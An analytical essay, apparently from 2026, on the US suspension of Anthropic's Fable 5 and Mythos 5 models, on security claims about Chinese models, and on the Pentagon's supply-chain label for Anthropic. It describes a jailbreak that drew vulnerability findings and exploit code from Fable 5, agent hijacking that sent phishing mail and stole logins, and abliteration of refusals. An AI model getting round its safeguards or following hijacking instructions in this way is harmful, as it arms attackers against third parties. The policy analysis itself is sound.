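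Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. At 5.21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting at President Trump's direction. Lutnick barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick after realising the order meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick said this was the goal.

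Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to some approved American organisations, citing "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter.

### What the jailbreak showed

The case for the suspension started from Anthropic's own claim, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that Mythos 5 is better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. The British government's tests of the earlier Mythos Preview make that claim believable. An effective way around Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have given serious hacking skills to anyone with an account.

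The evidence that Amazon had found such a way is much weaker. Its researchers gave the model code containing flaws that were already public or that they had planted, and got it to identify several of them despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The two sides described this output very differently. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has read Amazon's paper, described scripts for testing whether a fix had worked. They may have meant the same code, since a script that proves a flaw is still open can also be a first step towards exploiting it. Anthropic was also selective. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of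 the shutdown, mentioned "minor vulnerabilities" but not the exploit code, which the company acknowledged on 30 June.

Anthropic's best argument is that the jailbreak added almost no risk. In the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, at least eight, could reproduce the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did nothing to keep these particular flaws from attackers.

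Tests on easy flaws don't show what else the jailbreak could do. An old model and the jailbroken one might both find all ten easy flaws, but on ten hard ones the old model might find one and the jailbroken one eight. To find out, someone would have to try the same technique on hard flaws and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no skills unique to Mythos and reached only a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, which its filters block as a precaution. It has given outsiders too little detail to test this.

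### Who checked

No outside body appears to have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models and published the results. Moussouris believes she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper when she wrote Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She thought the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, and that other American models had almost all of Fable 5's capabilities, but she reports no tests of her own. Anthropic chose her to read the paper, though she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work, so her opposition to these controls was predictable. Her description of what the researchers did is more useful than her opinion of the policy, because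 Amazon or the government could contradict the description if it were wrong.

More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. They said other leading models had the same problem. But Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the paper. The letter is good evidence that security professionals feared losing a useful tool, but it adds little to her account of what Amazon found.

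CAISI, the government's testing body, examined Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Both could be true, since even very strong safeguards might let through something the NSA wanted blocked. It isn't clear from either account whether CAISI tried the same tasks on weaker models, which is the most important comparison. CAISI doesn't appear to have published its results.

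The same official said the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but did not say whether it finished any before Lutnick sent the letter. He sent it about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. An engineer would probably have needed a few hours to give the same code to GPT-5.5.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Others gave reasons afterwards. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the administration didn't treat other companies' models as national security threats because they hadn't reached Mythos's level.

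In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

Officials also had an older concern about who was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an administration-approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

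The worry about foreign access explains parts of the order that the jailbreak doesn't. The jailbreak got round Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to begin with, so the jailbreak was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from trusted partners. Distrust of some of those partners was a reason. It would also explain why the department restored Mythos 5 first, but only to approved American organisations. If foreign access was the main concern, the jailbreak was partly a pretext, though for acting on another security worry rather than a grudge.

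### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia and China, yet he restricted access for foreign nationals of every country. He didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

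More basically, letting someone use a model may not count as exporting it. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends questions and receives answers, without seeing the model's weights. In 2016 the department said that potential access to a technology isn't a release. It could now argue that foreign companies might train a copy on the model's answers (distillation). The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releases to foreigners exempt compiled software even though people can laboriously work out the source code from it.

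Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government's authority was plausible, partly because answers that help with cyberattacks might themselves count as controlled technology. But he noted that in January the House had passed a bill extending export law to remote access because existing controls had not traditionally covered it.

Doubtful legal authority is poor evidence of bad faith, since officials facing a new danger have to work with laws written for older ones. The lack of outside review is more troubling. Kessler said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. Experts from other departments might have asked whether weaker models could do the same things. Four members of Congress, two from each party, did raise this issue on 18 June, when they sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether the department had evaluated all models against the same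 standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler's testimony seems to be the fullest public reply so far, but he didn't answer that question.

### Amazon's interests

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason not to issue the warning. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so if Amazon owned a tenth of the company, a 5 per cent fall in that value would have cost it almost $5 billion. But Amazon also sells competing Nova models and has put about $15 billion into OpenAI, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban*. Jassy may not have expected a suspension either, in which case he didn't knowingly risk much.

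Jassy's warning is more informative than Amazon's holdings. He told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, so his warning gives little support for treating Anthropic's model more harshly than the rest. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. If the White House had asked for them, its officials were already looking for problems with the model, either as a sensible precaution or because they wanted a reason to act.

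### Precaution, overreaction or pressure

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the precautionary argument for stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. Some people think frightened officials overreacted, and others suspect the administration of pressuring a company that was already fighting it in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. We would expect different behaviour under each explanation.

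| | Justified precaution | Sincere overreaction | Pressure on Anthropic | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Officials show Anthropic the evidence at once and later publish what they safely can. | Officials have little evidence to show. | Officials keep the accusation vague and avoid outside checks. | Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence at first. They appear to have published no test results. |
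| **Rival models** | Officials apply one standard to all similar models. | Officials act on the model they heard about and turn to others later. | Officials leave rivals alone. | GPT-5.5 stayed available. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. |
| **Terms of release** | Anthropic fixes the problem and government testers confirm it. | Officials accept a modest fix once they calm down. | Anthropic gives way in unrelated disputes. | Anthropic added a filter and promised the government earlier access and computing power for tests. |

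Officials withheld details of the jailbreak from Anthropic, which counts against the view that the suspension was a justified precaution. They may have had good reasons to keep the jailbreak from the public, but Anthropic's engineers had to fix it, and withholding the details could only slow them down.

The treatment of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the administration wasn't simply punishing Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June, yet his company had to restrict its launch. He complained about "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). But the government gave OpenAI a request before launch and Anthropic an order after launch. In the first days after that order, it reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. It may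 have become more even-handed because critics kept asking why it had singled out Anthropic.

The terms of release are more consistent with officials overreacting than with officials using the suspension to pressure Anthropic. According to press accounts in mid-June, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. They eventually accepted a filter that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests, as Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic doesn't appear to have conceded anything in its dispute with the Pentagon.

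There is some evidence of hostility. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But Hegseth didn't issue the order, and Bessent, who took Jassy's warning, had earlier helped the White House re-engage with the company. It seems most likely that officials who already distrusted Anthropic sincerely overreacted.

The public evidence justified demanding a fix, and perhaps a pause of a day or two to try the same tasks on weaker models, but not suspending both models for everyone for more than two weeks. Unpublished government tests could change that judgement if they showed that the jailbreak worked on hard targets that weaker models couldn't manage.

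Kessler has since used the episode to pressure the whole industry. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new models before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't cooperate.

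## Are security claims about Chinese AI developers evidence or competition?

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had spread quickly since January. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. He used the same tests to promote American products and to warn about Chinese ones.

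People who call Chinese AI a security risk may mean that its safeguards are weak, that it has dangerous capabilities, that it repeats propaganda, that it gives China access to users' data, that its makers copied American models, or that China's military uses it. Evidence for one of these claims is rarely evidence for another. For example, a model that repeats the Communist Party's version of history may not be able to help a hacker.

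### Weak safeguards

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks a model into following malicious instructions while it is doing a job for someone else. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

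These are large differences, but the comparison was uneven. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their downloaded weights, not through the company's own service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains. Customers reach most American models through a service that can add filters. If an American model by itself would comply with 40 per cent of malicious requests, filters that stopped four-fifths of those would reduce the service's rate to 8 per cent. The fairest American comparison is gpt-oss, which is also an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), but NIST's summary doesn't give its results separately.

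Later tests had better results for Chinese developers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing working exploits and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether it answered those questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

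A business choosing an office assistant should care a great deal about hijacking, which mainly endangers the person using the model. Jailbreaking mainly endangers other people, but the scores for it matter less than they seem to, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its tendency to refuse requests, a process known as abliteration. Even a downloadable model that refused every harmful request in CAISI's tests would therefore offer little protection against a determined criminal, whether its developer was Chinese or American.

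### Dangerous capability

If criminals can remove a model's safeguards, the danger depends on what the model can do. American and British testers have both estimated how many months the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones.

CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the model's chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. It chooses the scores that best fit all the results. In May 2026, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would complete half the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

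DeepSeek reports that its model performs as well as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI's assessment is more credible, because CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that developers couldn't easily have trained on. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on a public mathematics test, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 92 per cent, but on CAISI's private programming test it scored 44 per cent, behind Opus 4.6 at 60 per cent.

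In July, the British government's institute, UK AISI, published its own estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated company networks. It found that the two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, performed like closed American models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

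| Chinese model | Tester and subject | Roughly equal to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
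| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes agree closely about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. That makes CAISI's figures more credible, since the British institute has no duty to promote American AI. However, the two work together and are not fully independent. UK AISI cautioned that it had tested only hacking and had probably underestimated the open models slightly. It also couldn't predict whether later open models would match the big jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

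The first evidence on that came within weeks, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which examined a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. The two institutes gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It could not use any of them to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so with 20 on average. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 took over the simulated 32-step company network that no model had completed before Mythos Preview. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

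Moonshot had announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. Anyone would then be able to download a less reliable form of a skill that Anthropic had restricted in April, partly because it was so rare. This is the best evidence in the dispute, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. However, it is evidence about open weights more than about China, since an American open-weight model with the same skills would be just as dangerous.

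Officials also use Chinese models' lag behind American ones to support opposite conclusions. If Chinese models are far behind, as Lutnick said, they add little danger to what American models already allow. Models that are only slightly behind may be dangerous, but they are also good products. It is hard to argue that DeepSeek's models are both too weak to be worth buying and too powerful to allow, though an official can reasonably say that they are too easily hijacked to trust.

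### Propaganda and data

CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It also reported that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. The test was one-sided by design, since it measured agreement only with Beijing's line. The bias is real and is a reason to warn readers and students about these models, but it is a weak reason to stop a programmer from using one to fix code.

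The claim about data depends on how people use the model. Typing questions into a Chinese company's app sends them to that company's servers, but running the downloaded weights on a private computer doesn't. UK AISI lists this among the benefits of open models. In testimony to a House committee in 2025, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich discussed DeepSeek's openness and privacy separately.

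CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so its tests provide no evidence about what happens to users' data. CAISI's duties include looking for back doors in foreign systems, but its main findings on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM don't mention any. That is only mildly reassuring, because a government might keep such a discovery secret.

### Copying by distillation

In 2026 the US government accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, meaning they trained their models on the outputs of American ones. China's Commerce Ministry replied in September that the charge was "groundless in fact and without basis in law", according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial practice and accused Washington of double standards.

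The denial is little evidence either way. The ministry's two arguments also fit together awkwardly, since a government that is sure its companies did nothing has less need to argue that what they did was normal. Developers do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the American complaint is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. The charge of double standards would be fair if Washington tolerated that among American companies.

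Outsiders can confirm that Chinese developers had the opportunity. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found "transfer stations" openly reselling access to Anthropic's Claude models for as little as a tenth of the official price. Someone could use these services to collect millions of answers anonymously, but many customers may simply want cheap programming help.

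Test results are even weaker evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at exploits than at other work. This is plausible, but a developer with less computing power, or one that had tuned its model to popular benchmarks, might get the same pattern. If 80 per cent of distilled models and 60 per cent of other models showed this pattern, seeing it would raise a 50 per cent probability of distillation to only 57 per cent.

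The best evidence of copying would be the American companies' records of which accounts sent which queries, and how often. Because the companies have a stake in the claim, an outside examiner would need to see the records. Proof of copying would by itself show only a commercial injury. Copying becomes a safety problem if the copy has a dangerous skill without the original's safeguards. Kimi K3 failed on all 41 of the hardest exploits, which suggests that any copying had not yet transferred the skill needed for them.

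### Military use

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, give one of the few concrete public examples of Chinese AI with a military purpose. Zhousidun is an image dataset of Chinese origin, made to train a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. It shows that somebody wanted such a model, but not that the Chinese navy has one that works.

It also has little to do with DeepSeek or Kimi. A model that recognises ships in pictures can be tiny. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a high-end AI chip. Banning Chinese chatbots or limiting the best chips would do little to stop a programme like that.

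### What American companies want

In his September essay calling for slower AI development, Dario Amodei also proposed limiting China's access to chips and American models and cracking down on distillation, which he wrote could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reported in the autumn that OpenAI now supported a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips and equipment. It also cited a July Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic, usually bitter rivals, were both warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models.

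Both companies could lose a great deal of business to those models. UK AISI calculated that one long attempt at attacking its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The $1.19 price is a security concern because criminals could easily afford it, but it is also a commercial threat to a company selling the $85 version. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how low prices and open weights bring Chinese developers more users, whose improvements then attract more users. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

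In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less. The American model was the small GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* noted that CAISI acknowledged limits in the comparison. By May 2026 CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. An office that only wanted to help American companies would have had good reason to omit that result, so publishing it makes CAISI's unfavourable findings about China more believable.

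Chinese commentators told Global Times that Amodei's motive was commercial. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect his company's competitive advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said AI companies gain by portraying their technology as dangerous, because governments and investors then treat them as strategic infrastructure. Global Times is a state newspaper and the Chinese government opposes the restrictions, so this criticism was as predictable as Amodei's warning.

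Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, has less obvious reason to take a side. She told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls for a slower pace was "very suspicious", but that the companies had "some safety concerns" as well as "some commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also thought many of the views about safety were "very genuinely held", but he warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

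The history supports a mixed reading. In July 2023, Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Chinese models did not yet seriously threaten his business, so he didn't invent the concern to counter Chinese competitors. But the argument already served Anthropic's interests, because a pause would have stopped its own work.

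### Beijing's warnings

China's government also warns its people about foreign AI. According to TechRadar, the Ministry of State Security, which runs both espionage and counter-espionage, said that people who reach American models through unofficial resellers may have their data weakly encrypted or stored, and may be sold a different model from the one they paid for. Qian's research shows that these resellers exist, which makes the warning plausible. But the risks come from the resellers, so the warning is poor evidence that American models are themselves unsafe. The ministry also gains if worried customers switch to Chinese models, which the Chinese government can supervise.

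China's possible limits on its own models are more revealing. The News International's *Beijing wants to curb overseas access to China's leading AI models* reported in 2026 that officials had met leading technology companies to discuss barring foreigners from the most advanced models. They had not settled the scope, and any rules might cover only future models. Under such a ban, Chinese companies would lose foreign customers and much of what they have gained through low prices. Accepting that loss would show that the government considered the models valuable, but not necessarily that it thought them dangerous, because a country may also restrict access to protect an industrial advantage.

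Beijing also has an interest in how other countries see its models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a government that wants to write the rules for AI as its own models catch up. Global Times presents Beijing as the champion of open technology, a claim that would be harder to make if Beijing closed off its best models.

### Chip limits as industrial policy

Gupta and Reddie, both at Berkeley, argue that the US government never defined what it was trying to prevent. Officials spoke of biological weapons and cyberattacks, but wrote rules about computing power because they could count chips and inspect shipments. A 2023 executive order, for example, applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Because there was no agreed danger to judge the rules against, debate shifted to what the rules cost American industry.

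Their main evidence is a series of reversals. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that limited exports of chips and model weights worldwide. Within four months, under a new president, it said it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on business and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

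The revenue share damages the security argument, because a share of the sales would do little to reassure a government that thought the chips would help an enemy build weapons. The rescinded framework is weaker evidence against it, since officials may sincerely disagree about a danger. The government might also have decided that the H200 was no longer good enough to matter. If so, it should have been able to produce tests to support that view.

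Gupta and Reddie are less convincing when they treat small military models as a reason to worry less about large ones. The hacking results show that some dangerous skills still appear first in the most advanced models. Gupta and Reddie don't claim that computing power is irrelevant, and they propose setting limits based on tests of what AI systems can do. They want CAISI to run those tests, with evaluators independent of the companies being assessed. CAISI would be independent of those companies, though it has its own stake in American dominance.

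### Racing to avoid rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines how American companies use the Chinese threat at home. He calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He says this belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead in AI will last, that rules slow companies down, and that racing ahead makes a country safer.

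His best evidence comes from companies' March 2025 submissions to the White House. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and in the same submission argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment. The habit predates the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

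Companies used the fear of China when they put the threat and their request in one document, but that doesn't show that they made the fear up. Abiri's pattern also fits Anthropic less well in 2026, when Amodei asked Congress to let agencies block unsafe models. And Abiri's claim that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months may make the lead look smaller than it is. On one well-known science test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96, but on CAISI's private programming test they scored 44 and 78. Still, a lead of four to eight months is short compared with the time it takes to rebuild a regulator, which supports Abiri's main point.

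Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, finds a similar habit in Beijing. Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest between great powers, and in 2023 their regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service before release, though they kept strict content rules and compulsory security assessments. Abiri admits that the evidence about Chinese motives is circumstantial, because officials there deliberate in private.

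### Who would have to obey?

It helps to ask whom each remedy would restrict, because speakers give something up when they propose one that would also restrict them.

| Remedy | Who wants it | Would it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on chips for China | Anthropic and, reportedly, OpenAI | No. Chinese developers and chip sellers would bear the cost. |
| Action against distillation by Chinese companies | Anthropic | Only if the same rule covered American companies. |
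| Avoiding unofficial access to American models | China's Ministry of State Security | No. Users and resellers would bear the cost. |
| Keeping foreigners off China's best models | Chinese officials, who are still discussing it | Yes. Chinese developers would lose customers. |
| Testing and incident reports for all of the riskiest general-purpose models | The European Union, with von Thun's support | Yes, though most of the largest developers are American or Chinese. |

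A remedy can fail this test without being a pretext. Countries with missiles have good reasons not to sell missile technology to their enemies, and nobody expects an export control to bind the country that imposes it. But American companies that ask for limits on Chinese competitors can't cite those limits as evidence of sincerity, the way Anthropic can cite its own training delay.

A rule can also apply to the company proposing it but barely affect that company. Suppose Congress banned publishing the weights of any model that could take over UK AISI's simulated network. The ban would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as to Moonshot, but those two already keep their best models closed, so they would lose little, while their cheapest competitors would lose their main attraction. A duty to report every serious incident would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more, since it would have covered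 the break-ins by their models in 2026.

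## How do courts and trade panels test a national security reason?

Outsiders who suspect a pretext usually have to infer officials' motives from their public statements. A judge can make officials hand over the documents behind a decision, which may show whether they found the danger before they decided or looked for it afterwards. In March 2026 Anthropic brought two cases against the US government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic won one in August and lost the other in September, on nearly the same facts.

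### The Pentagon contract

Both cases grew out of a contract dispute, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out both uses, yet the Pentagon had given the company a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

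On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and said that no company working for the military could do any business with Anthropic.

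Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, produced a four-page memo on the danger on 2 March, the next working day. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal decisions under two laws:

- a 2010 law on the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a national security system;
- a 2018 law on the risk that "any person" may do such things to a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

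Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places.

### Judge Lin's finding of pretext

Judge Rita Lin, in California, heard the case under the 2010 law. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction, which suspends a measure until the court can decide the case. At that stage she had to decide only who would probably win. According to Chambers (2026), she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" and suspected that officials had written their justification after Hegseth announced the result. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim and wrote that the Pentagon's reasons "appear pretextual".

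Her most direct evidence was the dates of the government's supporting documents. All but one came from 2 March or later. The exception, a contractor's background report from 26 February, contained no evidence of the danger. Several agencies had also worked with Anthropic for years without recording any supply-chain concerns.

Hegseth also skipped steps that the law required. He had to find that milder measures would not work and tell Congress which ones he had considered, but his letters only asserted the conclusion. The regulations required a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but it was written by Michael, who ran research and engineering and was bargaining with the company he was assessing.

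The remedy was much wider than the danger. A fear of sabotage in weapons systems doesn't explain why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a military contractor couldn't use it for unrelated civilian work. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors.

Officials also changed their account of the danger. Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government didn't dispute this. A week later Michael wrote only about the risk of hidden changes in a future version. He may have misunderstood the technology and then switched to a better argument. But the new argument applies to any AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings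 users can't inspect. That left "trust" as the only reason for singling out Anthropic, and much of the evidence for distrust was what the company had said to the press.

A supplier can be both essential and dangerous, since an army has most to fear from an unreliable company when it depends on that company. Lin therefore made too much of Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which she thought showed that he considered Anthropic essential rather than dangerous. It is harder to explain why Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a security risk, to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

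### The D.C. Circuit's answer

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the label under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of that law because it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he had no reason to doubt that it did so "with noble intentions". But he held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", a line Anthropic later quoted, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reported.

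The "why" in that sentence refers to the supplier's motive, not the government's. But the difference between the laws also affects how easily a court can detect a pretext. Under the 2010 law, the Pentagon needed some evidence that Anthropic was hostile, and Lin could see that it had none. Under the 2018 law, it could point out that Claude refuses some tasks, which Anthropic says openly. If officials had wanted to punish the company for some other reason, they could have cited the same fact.

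The majority also thought the Pentagon's worry was reasonable. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He noted that the model had refused tasks for government users and that there had been a dispute over its use in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

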